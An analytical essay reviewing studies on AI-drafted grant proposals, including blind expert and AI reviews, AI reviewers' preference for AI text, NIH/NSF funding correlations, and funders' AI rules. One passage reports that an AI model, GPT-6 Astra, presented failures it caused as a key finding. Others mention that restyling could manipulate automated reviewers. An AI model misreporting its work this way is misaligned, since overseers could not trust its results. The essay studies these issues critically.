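Writers who want to disclose their use of AI have to remember what it did. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) tested this memory with 184 people. Participants came up with five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences, covering all four combinations. About a week later, they saw the sentences again and said whether each idea and each sentence had been their own or made with AI.

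| How the item came about | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92% | 92% |
| AI idea, own sentence | 38% | 79% |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64% | 80% |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79% | 89% |

When participants had written a sentence about an AI idea, they wrongly claimed the idea as their own 62% of the time, a higher error rate than guessing would have produced. They probably assumed that an idea was theirs if the wording sounded like theirs, since 58% said they had used clues such as tone and grammar. Their average confidence was about 80 out of 100 in the mixed cases, but for ideas, confidence did not help to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

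This matters for a researcher who takes a scientific question from an agent and writes the proposal herself. A month later, she might sincerely report that the question was her own. By the test that Weaver and colleagues propose for research articles, she would need to disclose a substantive AI contribution that she no longer remembered. A log of the agent's work would be more reliable than her memory. However, the experiment used short, unrelated items, and people may better remember where an idea came from when they have planned a year of work around it.

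An agent-written document is closer to the last row, where people were usually right that the work was not theirs. They were also less likely to remember such work, recognising 88% of the items they had made entirely with AI, compared with about 98% of those they had made entirely alone. Zindulka and colleagues also cite a small study in which people who wrote essays with a language model recalled less of their own texts than people who wrote unaided. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar pattern in programming, with higher performance but lower retention and reduced ownership.

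Recognising a text is also much easier than defending it. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), the instructors of a course at New York University's business school describe students who submitted thoughtful project analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in their own work when questioned in class. The instructors thought the gap was too consistent to be explained by nerves, and they blame AI. But they did not measure who had used it, and some students may have relied on a teammate or forgotten.

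Mirończuk thinks people who sign agent-written documents should be able to defend the claims in them, but researchers have yet to test properly whether they can. A reviewer who reads a proposal without speaking to the applicant can't tell. An experiment could have people sign a report that an agent drafted, question them about it a week later, and compare their answers with those of people who wrote their own. It could also vary how closely the signers steered the agent and how carefully they reviewed its draft, to show whether checking a text teaches them enough to defend it.

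## Human and AI grant proposals judged blind

Grant reviewers can seldom question applicants, so they mostly judge an agent's draft from its text. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) compared research proposals written by people and by AI, and the reviewers did not know which were which. The study's team is separate from the one behind FundingClaw.

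The study covered eight projects, on topics ranging from the debris that lasers leave on ceramics to the surroundings of merging black holes. For each one, a specialist wrote a title, a background paragraph and a goal without using AI. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic turned these into a one-page plan. A student from outside the specialty gave the same three items to ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek with a fixed prompt and kept each model's first answer unedited. Every plan had a one-sentence background, a one-sentence goal and up to five steps with time estimates, in under 300 words. This produced 32 proposals, eight by people and 24 by AI.

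The AI plans were generated between June and September 2025. One version of the paper lists GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3 as the models used, but in another Liu and colleagues say that the students used whatever model version was available, which could have included reasoning models and GPT-5. Either way, a single prompt produced the text. An agent such as FundingClaw also chooses the scientific questions, searches the literature and revises its draft, so the study tests only how well AI plans a project that someone else has thought up, which is one part of an agent's job.

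Four faculty members and senior postdocs reviewed all 32 proposals, scoring each from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They were co-authors of the paper, so they knew what the study was about, but nobody had told them how many of the proposals came from AI. Two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, reviewed the same proposals with the same instructions.

### A tie among the human reviewers

The human reviewers gave the AI plans an average score of 3.51 and the human plans 3.52. Each cell in the table shows the average for the 24 AI plans, followed by the average for the eight human plans.

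| Criterion | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | 3.77 / 3.69 | 4.88 / 3.75 | 4.96 / 3.75 |
| Methods suited to the goal | 3.46 / 3.72 | 4.71 / 4.13 | 4.50 / 3.75 |
| Planning of resources and tools | 3.55 / 3.38 | 4.34 / 3.13 | 4.38 / 3.25 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risk | 3.24 / 3.31 | 3.96 / 3.38 | 3.80 / 3.13 |
| All four | 3.51 / 3.52 | 4.47 / 3.59 | 4.41 / 3.47 |

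People slightly preferred the human plans on methods and the AI plans on resources, but neither difference is large compared with the spread between projects. The three AI models differed more from one another than from the human authors. DeepSeek averaged 3.74 and ChatGPT 3.25, with the human plans between them.

With only eight projects and such varied scores, the human and AI averages could easily have come out equal even if the true difference were about half a point in either direction. The human reviewers rated the human plan higher in five of the eight projects, and the averages were equal partly because one human plan, for the black-hole project, scored only 2.4. The other seven human plans averaged about 3.7. Some of the people who wrote the human plans may have put in little effort, since no money depended on the result.

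Reviewers guessed whether a person or an AI had written each proposal before they scored it, so their guesses may also have affected the scores. They identified 79% of the AI plans and wrongly suspected 28% of the human ones. If they had taken a hypothetical half point off every plan they believed was AI-written, the AI plans would have lost 0.40 points on average and the human plans 0.14. Equal final scores would then mean that reviewers would have rated the AI plans about a quarter of a point higher without the penalty. Comparing the scores each proposal got from reviewers who did and didn't suspect AI would show whether this happened. Liu and colleagues did try scoring before guessing, but only with an AI reviewer.

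In this study, the text effect was probably small for one-page plans read by suspicious experts. The study has no evidence on the label effect, because nobody told the reviewers who had written each plan. The criteria concerned the plan and not the applicant, so a reviewer could have given a plan a 4 for clarity while finding it impersonal or doubting that the applicant could carry it out.

### What gave the proposals away

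In brief explanations of their guesses, the reviewers said they suspected AI when a plan looked "too clean", followed a tight five-step template, had no citations, gave round-number or unrealistic timelines, listed irrelevant tools or used machine-learning buzzwords. They guessed that a person had written a plan when it cited papers by author and year, especially the applicant's own, contained odd jargon such as "donuts" and "blobs", had a modest scope, used "we" or mentioned a project that suggested a particular institute.

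Most of the cues that reviewers took as human suggest a particular researcher with a history in the field. These cues are easy to misread, and the same feature often struck one reviewer as human and another as artificial. One reviewer guessed "AI" only because they had "already selected two humans".

The paper reprints all four plans for one project, on whether a certain kind of field could have driven the rapid expansion of the early universe. They show how far the cues could mislead:

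- All four plans have exactly five steps, the human one included, because the instructions set five as the maximum.
- The human plan cites no papers and never says "we".
- ChatGPT's plan mentions LiteBIRD, a planned Japanese-led satellite, and reviewers elsewhere treated a reference to LiteBIRD as a sign of an insider.

Timelines were a better guide. The human plan, which is presented as an internship, totals 12 to 16 weeks. The AI plans take 12, 15 and 20 months to reach the same goal. ChatGPT's plan ends with five months for "risk mitigation & dissemination".

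Another of the reviewers' cues was a language-model step that looked tacked on. But in the laser project, the specialist's goal included a suggestion to use large language models "where useful", so a plan may have contained such a step only because a person suggested it.

The researchers had also used ChatGPT to correct typos and grammar in every human plan, with minimal changes. The "human" proposals were therefore lightly AI-edited, which removed an obvious cue and probably made the reviewers' task harder. Reviewers saw four versions of the same project, which probably made the task easier because an outlier stands out. A real panel would not have that advantage.

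An agent would leave fewer of these cues. FundingClaw draws on the literature and the applicant's earlier work, so its drafts could contain author-year citations, self-citations and their usual jargon. A researcher who has read the list above could also ask any model for a modest scope and a timeline in weeks. The 79% figure is for text generated from a single prompt in 2025, and reviewers would probably recognise fewer agent-written proposals today.

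### What a reviewer's suspicion is worth

Reviewers guessed the source correctly 76 out of 96 times for AI proposals (79%) and 23 out of 32 times for human ones (72%). Individual reviewers' accuracy ranged from 59% to 88%. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with the 75% a reviewer would have scored by always answering "AI", since three-quarters of the proposals came from AI.

This is why overall accuracy is a poor guide to what a suspicion means in a real competition. There, the useful figure is the probability that AI wrote a proposal, given that a reviewer thinks so. It depends on the share *s* of proposals that AI wrote, and Bayes' rule gives it:

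probability of AI, given suspicion = 0.79 × *s* / (0.79 × *s* + 0.28 × (1 − *s*))

The top line is the share of all proposals that are AI-written and suspected. The bottom line adds the human proposals that reviewers wrongly suspect. These are 28% of human proposals, because reviewers recognised only 72% as human.

If ten of 100 proposals were AI-written, a reviewer with these error rates would suspect about eight of them, but also about 25 of the 90 that people wrote. Only 24% of those suspicions would be right. If half of the 100 were AI-written, the reviewer would suspect about 40 of those and 14 of the others, and 74% of the suspicions would be right.

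| Share of proposals that AI wrote | AI wrote a proposal that a reviewer suspects | AI wrote a proposal that a reviewer accepts as human |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 74% | 23% |
| 75% (as in the study) | 89% | 47% |
| 90% | 96% | 72% |

The last column shows that, conversely, a reviewer's belief that a person wrote a proposal becomes less reliable as AI writes a larger share of them. When AI writes nine in ten, that belief is usually wrong.

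These figures are rough because the false-suspicion rate comes from 32 guesses about eight texts. Even if those guesses were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 16% to 45%, which means the 24% in the first row could be anywhere from 16% to 35%. A second reviewer who independently suspected the same proposal would raise the 24% only to 47%. Real reviewers share ideas about what AI writing looks like, so their judgments aren't independent and a second opinion would add less.

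Honest applicants also have reason to worry. If each of four reviewers has a 28% chance of suspecting a proposal that its author wrote unaided, there is a 73% chance that at least one of them will. The true figure would be lower if reviewers tend to suspect the same proposals, but someone on the panel would still often doubt a person's own work.

The reviewers in this experiment looked for AI because the researchers had asked them to. The Michigan participants who read Alex's emails were not asked to, and they mostly assumed that a person had written them. When readers do look for AI, their success varies with the material. Akpinar and colleagues' participants identified very few AI-written abstracts, though they could also answer that AI had been partly involved, while the physicists had to choose between human and AI.

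Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 classified all 32 proposals correctly and named much the same cues as the people did. Liu and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence of reliable detection. The test included only eight human plans, so a model that got all eight right could still wrongly suspect as many as 31% of human plans in general. If it did, and one proposal in ten were AI-written, only 26% of the proposals it suspected would be AI-written, even if it caught every AI proposal. That is hardly better than the people did. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognised all eight human plans but only two-thirds of the AI ones.

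### Why the AI reviewers preferred AI plans

Both AI reviewers scored the AI plans about 0.9 points above the human ones, and together they preferred the AI versions in all eight projects. If they had had no preference, this would happen by chance once in 256 times. The gap was widest on clarity, where the AI plans got close to full marks, and on resources. (The paper calls the gap on methods the smallest, but in its own figures the gap on feasibility is as small or smaller.)

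The AI reviewers' preference for the AI plans did not come from recognizing them as AI-written. A version of the ChatGPT reviewer that scored every proposal before judging its origin still gave the AI plans 4.51 and the human ones 3.50. Sonnet 4.6 mistook a third of the AI plans for human work and still preferred the AI plans overall, by about half a point, which is less than the "roughly a point" the researchers report for all the AI reviewers.

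General leniency does not explain the AI reviewers' higher scores for AI plans either, because it would have raised the scores of the human plans too. The AI reviewers in Liu and colleagues' study gave the human plans 3.59 and 3.47, almost exactly what people gave them, and scored only the AI plans higher than people did. For papers, however, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) finds that language models give higher ratings than human reviewers do. Of 50 reviews that a Llama model wrote for papers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 47 contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution", compared with 44 of 192 human reviews.

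*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gives three possible explanations for why models like AI text. The text may be better, models may like what is familiar, or they may consider a certain style good and so both write in it and reward it. In Liu and colleagues' study, the Claude and ChatGPT reviewers both scored ChatGPT's plans highest and Claude's lowest of the three AI authors, which counts somewhat against the idea that models favour their own family. However, the reviewers were much newer than the models that wrote the plans, so neither was judging anything it might have written itself.

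Nobody carried out the projects, so it is harder to tell whether the plans were really better. The researchers call the gap a bias, which assumes that the human scores are about right. One detail supports their interpretation. The AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's plans the highest marks, while people gave them the lowest, below the human plans, so the two groups disagreed about which plans were good and not just about how high to score them.

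The rubric may explain this. A 5 for resources requires a proposal to specify its data, software, AI tools and computing needs "with precision", and a 5 for feasibility requires it to address risks clearly. AI plans tended to have long lists of tools and a standard risk-reduction step. A reviewer that checks whether such items are present will reward them, but one who considers whether the project needs them may not. The human reviewers did sometimes complain about irrelevant tools. The human authors also knew the four criteria but seem to have followed them less closely.

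There is also evidence that wording alone affects AI reviewers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) changed the language of papers without changing the research, and the AI reviews changed. The paper points out that people could use this to manipulate automated reviews. A grant applicant might influence the review of a sound proposal just by having an agent rewrite it.

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), models acting as reviewers scored AI-written papers above matched human-written ones, and human papers won only 19% of head-to-head comparisons under two of the three reviewing models. The researchers then had two people judge each of the 15 pairs with the widest gaps in favour of the AI paper. These judges chose the human paper 57% of the time and the AI paper 33%, with the rest ties, so they usually did not share the models' strongest preferences for AI text. The models were most likely to have erred on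 these pairs, so the result doesn't show how often AI reviewers are wrong in general.

A preference for AI text would also matter for agents that check their own drafts. If FundingClaw's reviewing agent prefers the same kind of text as its writing agent, a high score may mostly reflect that the draft reads like AI text.

If a panel averaged one AI reviewer's scores with those of three people, the preference found in this study would put AI plans ahead by about 0.2 points. That is nearly half the gap between the highest-rated and lowest-rated of the four authors in the human reviewers' scores. Applicants who wrote their own proposals would be at a disadvantage that none of the human reviewers intended, which is one argument for funders' limits on AI in review.

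### A correlation that arises by itself

For each project, Liu and colleagues compared the human plan's score with the gap between the average AI score and the human score. In the human reviewers' scores, the correlation between the two was −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Liu and colleagues conclude that the AI plans had the advantage mainly where the human plan was weak, and that the comparison depends on how much effort each person put into their plan.

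The trouble is that the human plan's score is in both quantities. Call it *H*, and call the average AI score for the same project *A*. The researchers correlated *H* with *A* − *H*. If reviewers happen to be harsh on one human plan, *H* goes down and *A* − *H* goes up by the same amount, whatever the AI plans are like. The covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together, makes this exact:

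cov(*H*, *A* − *H*) = cov(*H*, *A*) − var(*H*)

If the human and AI scores are unrelated, cov(*H*, *A*) is zero and only −var(*H*) remains. A variance is never negative, so the result is below zero whenever the human scores differ at all. Dividing by the two standard deviations turns the covariance into a correlation:

*r* = −*s*<sub>H</sub> / √(*s*<sub>H</sub>² + *s*<sub>A</sub>²)

Here *s*<sub>H</sub> and *s*<sub>A</sub> are the standard deviations of the human and AI scores across projects. If they are equal and the scores are unrelated, *r* is −0.71.

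The expected correlation is closer to −1 here, because *A* is an average of three proposals and averages vary less. The paper reports *s*<sub>H</sub> as 0.59 and the spread for each AI model as 0.47, 0.43 and 0.52. This makes *s*<sub>A</sub> about 0.27 if the three models' scores vary independently from project to project, and about 0.47 if they rise and fall together. Unrelated human and AI scores would therefore produce a correlation between −0.78 and −0.91. With only eight projects, the reported −0.95 is not clearly different from either end of that range.

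The correlation also doesn't show how *A* and *H* are related. With *s*<sub>A</sub> at 0.27, a value of −0.95 arises if *A* and *H* have a correlation of about 0.9, meaning AI and people did well on the same projects, but also if their correlation is about −0.5, meaning AI did better where people did worse. The −0.96 that the researchers report for the AI reviewers has the same problem. Plotting *A* against *H* would have avoided it.

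The conclusion about effort may still be true. If the AI plans are all of similar quality, their advantage must be larger where the person wrote a poor plan, and the weak black-hole plan shows that one such case can shift an average. But the arithmetic alone would give a figure close to −0.95, so that result adds little evidence that human effort explains the pattern.

### Ideas, newer models and plans that have to work

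Every proposal in the study was based on a human's idea. The four criteria left out novelty, which real panels care about a great deal. An agent that chose the scientific questions would have to come up with novel ideas itself. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas but somewhat less feasible.

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), which compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist, suggests a different weakness. The newest models designed better studies than his but mostly failed to pick better questions. Political economy is very different from cosmology, but if the result carries over, today's models would beat the 2025 plans on methods. It would then make sense for a researcher to choose the question herself and leave the planning to an agent, and she would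 have a better claim to the proposal than someone who took both from the agent.

Tests by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, point the other way on planning. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a round in which six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, including research design, with about as much context as a new employee would get. The best two met 65% of Epoch's requirements for its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers a round with newer models, and again none of the six met the group's standard for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models in the earlier round could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments somebody could run. This fits the blind reviews, where feasibility was the AI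 plans' weakest criterion with every reviewer.

One of Epoch's examples shows a fault that blind review is unlikely to catch. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In a one-page proposal, the same mistake would be a single number in the third step, and only a reviewer who knew the method well would notice that it was too small.

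## AI use and funding success at NIH and NSF

In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied real funding competitions at two US agencies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most other sciences. By contrast, no money depended on the physicists' plans, and the reviewers knew that AI had written some of them. Two large universities provided the proposals their staff had submitted with start dates from 2021 to 2025, about 1,600 to NSF and 4,100 to NIH. These include rejected proposals, which usually stay confidential. The researchers also used the public abstracts of every award the agencies made over the same period, about 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH.

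The submissions include both funded and unfunded proposals, but only from two universities. The awards cover the whole country but include only funded proposals, so the researchers used them to study what people proposed and published, not whether AI use helped anyone win funding.

### Estimating AI's share of an abstract

Nobody had recorded which applicants used AI, so the researchers estimated it from the words in each abstract. They used a method that Liang and colleagues had developed for scientific papers:

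1. Take 6,000 abstracts from each agency for grants that began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as examples of human writing.
2. Have GPT-3.5 reduce each abstract to bullet points and then expand the points into a full text of similar length.
3. For each word, calculate the share of sentences containing it in the original abstracts and in the rewritten ones.
4. For a new abstract, find the mixture of human and rewritten sentences that best fits the words in it.

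The AI's share of the mixture is called α. With a single word, the calculation is simple. Suppose that "crucial" appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of rewritten ones (invented figures). In a mixture, the expected rate is

rate = (1 − α) × 1% + α × 11%

If "crucial" turns up in 2% of the sentences in a large batch of abstracts, α is 10%. One word is useless for a single abstract, though. In an abstract of ten sentences, a single "crucial" makes the rate 10% and α 90%, while none at all makes α zero. The method therefore combines many words. It calculates how probable each sentence would be if a person had written it (*P*) and if GPT-3.5 had (*Q*), by multiplying together the probabilities that each word on the list is present or absent. It then chooses the α between 0 and 1 that maximises

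sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × *P* + α × *Q*]

Average α was stable until late 2022 and rose sharply from 2023, as expected if it measures AI use. In the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the estimates formed two clusters, one near zero and another around 10% to 15%. The researchers interpret this as a split between people who largely avoided AI and people who used it substantively. Some of the clustering at zero comes from the method, because an abstract with fewer AI-typical words than the average human-written one cannot score below zero.

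An α of 12% means that a ten-sentence abstract has the vocabulary expected if GPT-3.5 had written about one of its sentences. The model may have written one sentence or lightly edited all ten. An abstract that GPT-3.5 wrote entirely should score close to 100%, so the abstracts in the second cluster look AI-assisted rather than agent-written.

Newer models may not share GPT-3.5's habits, which complicates this. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted 68 words and phrases typical of AI in 221,425 funded abstracts from NSF, NIH and the UK's main public funder. Their frequency rose by 27% to 54% after ChatGPT's release, but at NSF and the UK funder it has since fallen well below its peak in 2024–2025. Naser lists better models and more careful writers among the possible reasons, and warns against treating such markers as a stable measure of AI use. An abstract written by a recent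 agent could therefore have a low α and appear human-written in this data.

### How close a proposal is to funded work

The researchers also measured semantic distinctiveness, which is how much a proposal's content differs from what the agency recently funded. SPECTER2, a language model trained on scientific texts, converts each abstract into a list of numbers, and abstracts on similar subjects get similar lists. The cosine distance between two abstracts depends on the angle between their lists, treated as arrows, and is zero when the arrows point the same way. The researchers averaged each abstract's distances from all the abstracts the agency had funded the year before, then ranked the results within each agency and year from 0 to 100, with 100 the most distinctive.

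They related α to this rank, to funding and to later publications with the same regression:

outcome = β × α + δ × log(funding) + year + field + investigator + error

The investigator term gives each person their own baseline, so β depends on how each person's proposals differ from one another. Suppose a researcher's proposal with no AI ranks 60th for distinctiveness, and her next, with an α of 20%, ranks 55th. The five-point drop affects the estimate, but whether her proposals generally rank higher or lower than a colleague's does not.

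This controls for personal traits that stay the same, such as talent, reputation or native language. It also removes a weakness of the word method, which gives a raised α to every proposal by someone who has always written "crucial". It does not control for things that change from one proposal to the next. A researcher might use AI mainly for safe, routine projects and write the adventurous ones herself. Or she might submit a proposal without AI in 2023, lose, and revise it with AI in 2024, and the new version could succeed because it answers the reviewers' criticisms. The researchers therefore describe their results as correlations, not as effects of AI.

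### What went with heavier use

The researchers compared abstracts at the 25th percentile of α ("low" use) with those at the 75th ("high" use):

| Outcome | NSF, high compared with low use | NIH, high compared with low use |
|---|---|---|
| Rank for distinctiveness (awards) | about 5 points lower | about 4 points lower |
| Chance of funding (submissions) | no detectable difference | about 4 percentage points higher |
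| Papers in the first one to two years (awards) | no detectable difference | about 5% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited (awards) | no detectable difference | no detectable difference |

The coefficient for NIH funding is 0.191, so a 4-percentage-point rise implies a gap in α of about 0.21 between low and high use. The 75th percentile is therefore somewhat above the 10% to 15% cluster.

Four percentage points is a large advantage in these competitions. *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* (DrugMonkey, 2026), a blog post by a pseudonymous biomedical researcher, puts NIH's overall success rate at about 20% in recent years and 13% in fiscal 2025. Four more points would mean a fifth more grants at a 20% success rate and nearly a third more at 13%, although the rates at the two universities may have differed from NIH's overall rates. Given the standard error, the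 plausible range for the gain is roughly 2 to 6 points.

The true range is probably wider, because the NIH analysis treats co-investigators on a proposal as separate cases even though they share one result, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The analysis covers 1,783 proposals with a known result but has 5,632 observations, because it counts a proposal once for each of its investigators and each of its fields. The researchers adjusted for repeated observations of the same person, but that doesn't account for co-investigators sharing a result. Their findings were similar when they allowed only one field per proposal.

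The NIH advantage appears only when the researchers compare investigators with themselves. The same gap in α is associated with a gain of 0.8 points without adjustment and 1.3 points after adjusting for year and field, neither detectably different from zero. The association with papers changes direction, from about 4% fewer papers without adjustment to 5% more with all adjustments. Heavier AI users may be people who win less funding and publish less anyway, which would hide a gain for each individual. But adjusting for investigator also gives more weight to proposals with many investigators, which could explain some of the change.

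### Whether NSF is really different

The funding results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that the consequences of AI use depend on the agency. The NSF estimate is close to zero but imprecise. For the same gap in α, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4, so NSF applicants could have had the same advantage as NIH applicants without the study detecting it. The difference between the two agencies' coefficients is 0.168, with a standard error of about 0.106, and could be due to chance.

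The results for publications clearly differ between NIH and NSF. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical and clinical grants, so NIH's concentration on medicine does not explain it. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) reports that the difference in funding also remained among these grants, but the paper makes this comparison only for publications.

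In Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants*, Qian suggests that NIH's review norms may favour incremental projects that will reliably produce papers, and that AI drafting helps proposals fit that template. He calls this speculation. AI-heavy proposals at NSF were also less distinct from funded work, but the researchers found no funding advantage there, so resemblance to funded work cannot fully explain the advantage at NIH.

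The association between α and funding could also come from the word-based method used to estimate α. Earlier work has linked promotional language to funding success, and GPT-3.5 often uses words such as "innovative" and "pivotal". The researchers removed 139 promotional words and α hardly changed, so the method is not picking up obvious hype. The paper does not report running the funding regression on proposals written before ChatGPT. If a high α also went with success in those proposals, the advantage would come from a writing style that some people already had.

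### From a funded grant to credibility

Nobody in this study rated an applicant's competence, trustworthiness or goodwill, and a grant is only indirect evidence that reviewers believed the applicant. Reviewers consider the science, the plan and the applicant's record together, and agency staff then choose among the well-scored proposals. DrugMonkey reports that many applications with scores in the best 10% went unfunded in fiscal 2025.

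Reviewers also judged the proposals without a label showing how much AI had contributed. The NIH result therefore does not measure the disclosure penalty or show what would happen to an applicant whose AI use came out during review. It is closer to a measure of the text effect, and it fits the blind ratings of the physics plans in that human reviewers did not mark AI wording down when nobody pointed it out. But the AI-heavy proposals also differed in content, so the result does not isolate the text effect.

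NSF may be a partial exception. According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use but does not require it, so some of its reviewers may have read a disclosure. If they scored those applicants lower, that could have cancelled out a gain from AI wording. The researchers had no record of who disclosed, so they could not test this.

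The result would also mean something different if AI had written the reviews, because Claude and ChatGPT strongly preferred AI-written physics plans. NIH (2026) prohibits reviewers from using generative AI for their critiques, and Qian says that, as far as his team knows, both agencies rely on human review. Some reviewers may break the rule, but it is reasonable to treat the judgements as mostly human.

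It is doubtful how far the finding applies to agent-written proposals. The researchers had only the abstracts, while reviewers read the full application. An applicant could have written the abstract herself and had an agent write the research plan, or the reverse. The regression is also a poor guide to fully AI-written abstracts, because the estimates of α cluster near zero and around 10% to 15%, and the trend may not be linear beyond them. Extending the line to an α of 100% would give such an abstract a 19-point better chance at NIH than one with no AI. Light editing may clarify a good idea, whereas an agent that writes everything may introduce the irrelevant tools and unrealistic timelines that the physics reviewers noticed. NIH's rule against applications "substantially developed by AI" dates from July 2025, too late to have affected many of these proposals.

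The publication results offer a rough test of whether reviewers were right to fund the successful applicants. AI-heavy awards at NIH produced slightly more papers than other awards, whereas one would expect fewer if AI had made weak projects look convincing. However, people who start using AI for proposals probably start using it for papers too, which could raise their output regardless of the project's quality. The researchers could also follow these grants for only one or two years, while output from older grants typically peaked two to four years after the start. It is too early to say whether AI-heavy grants lead to fewer important discoveries.

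### Whether a conventional proposal is an impersonal one

AI could make proposals look alike by giving them similar prose or by steering people towards the same topics. To separate the two, the researchers measured how far the 2021 abstracts that GPT-3.5 had rewritten were from the grants funded the year before. On average, the rewritten abstracts were almost exactly as distinctive as the originals.

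If wording alone made AI-heavy proposals less distinctive, the regressions imply that rewriting an entire abstract should lower its distinctiveness rank by about 18 points at NSF and 24 at NIH. A shift that large would have been hard to miss, and the test did not find one, so AI-heavy proposals probably do contain more conventional ideas.

The test doesn't show that AI made the ideas conventional. GPT-3.5 was told to keep the content, whereas an applicant might ask a model to suggest aims or make a project more fundable, and FundingClaw chooses scientific questions itself. It is equally possible that people use AI more often for projects that were already conventional. Northwestern Innovation Institute's *AI is changing who wins research grants* states that convergence "is happening at the level of ideas", but the paper says only that the evidence is consistent with this.

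The loss of distinctiveness also depends on which model supplies the examples of AI writing. The researchers repeated the analysis with Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and with Gemini the link between α and distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suggest that Gemini's vocabulary is a poor match for AI-assisted writing from 2023, when most applicants who used AI used ChatGPT. That is plausible, but Claude 3 Haiku also came out after 2023, and they report no loss of significance with it.

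Even if the loss of distinctiveness is real, it is little evidence of a loss of personal quality. The distinctiveness score barely changed when GPT-3.5 replaced nearly all of each author's phrasing, so it is a good measure of ideas but does not measure voice. A researcher could describe a fashionable cancer target in prose that any colleague would recognise as hers, and a very unusual project could be described in a model's generic style. The study's closest measure of voice is its comparison of the words used by GPT-3.5 and by people. GPT-3.5 favoured "delve", "crucial" and "intricate", while people used plainer words such as "work", "help" and "develop". Abstracts with a higher α also scored as more complex on a readability formula that combines sentence length with syllables per word. Shared vocabulary of this kind may make applicants sound alike, but nobody asked reviewers whether it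 did.

Another result counts against treating conventional proposals as impersonal. The researchers measured how far each proposal was from the same investigator's proposals over the previous two years and found no detectable link between this distance and AI use. People who used more AI were still proposing the kind of work they usually did. A proposal can be closer to funded work without being further from the investigator's previous work.

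The loss of distinctive ideas may matter more to funders than to individual applicants. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists who use AI propose less distinctive ideas for federal research grants*, mentions a study of more than 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI tools published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics across science shrank by nearly 5%. Similarly, a conventional proposal may be a sensible choice for an applicant even if an agency would be worse off funding many of them.

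### What reviewers may rely on next

The NIH advantage comes from comparing proposals with more AI to proposals with less, at a time when many applicants used little or none. Because the number of grants is limited, the advantage should shrink as more applicants use AI. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, Rees and Wilsdon predict that reviewers could soon face so many high-quality submissions that their choices become largely arbitrary.

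Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, expect panels to respond by giving more weight to preliminary data, established collaborations and a record of finished projects. Credibility would then depend less on the document and more on who submits it. Trattner and LaRosa point out that such evidence partly reflects earlier funding. They cite a 2018 study of Dutch early-career researchers with nearly identical review scores, in which those who won a grant received more than twice as much further funding over the next eight years as those who did not. Research achievements made possible by the first grant did not explain the difference. If panels do change in this way, a polished draft from an AI agent would help newcomers little, because reviewers would be looking for evidence that often takes a previous grant to produce.

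## Funders' rules on whose work a proposal is

Research funders use different tests to decide whether a proposal drafted by an AI agent counts as the applicant's own work. The test may be who wrote it, who is responsible for it, or whether the applicant disclosed the AI's role. A researcher who corrects and signs a FundingClaw draft could therefore be ineligible at one funder and break no rule at another.

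### NIH and original ideas

NIH has the strictest rule. It expects research teams to propose original ideas. NIH (2025) announced that, from the application round of 25 September 2025, it would not regard applications as the applicants' original ideas if they, or sections of them, were "substantially developed by AI". NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025), a shorter explanation for applicants, adds that it will not consider such applications.

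Neither document defines "substantially". NIH accepts AI help with "limited aspects" of an application to reduce administrative burden, but does not say where the limit lies. The test applies to each section, so a researcher who supplied all the ideas and had an agent write only the methods section may have broken the rule.

The rule is about ideas, but NIH enforces it partly with software that detects AI-generated text, which doesn't show whose ideas a proposal contains. When Qian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reword abstracts, the ideas stayed about as distinctive as before. A researcher who took her scientific question from an agent but wrote the proposal herself could pass a check of its wording. Geraint Rees told Times Higher Education that attempts to detect AI produce "a huge number of false positives" and that nobody can enforce a ban.

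If NIH detects AI after making an award, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded health research. Meanwhile, it can disallow costs, withhold future awards, or suspend or terminate the grant. The sentence on penalties has the phrase "the detection of AI" without repeating "substantially", so it is unclear whether AI help that NIH permits could also start an inquiry.

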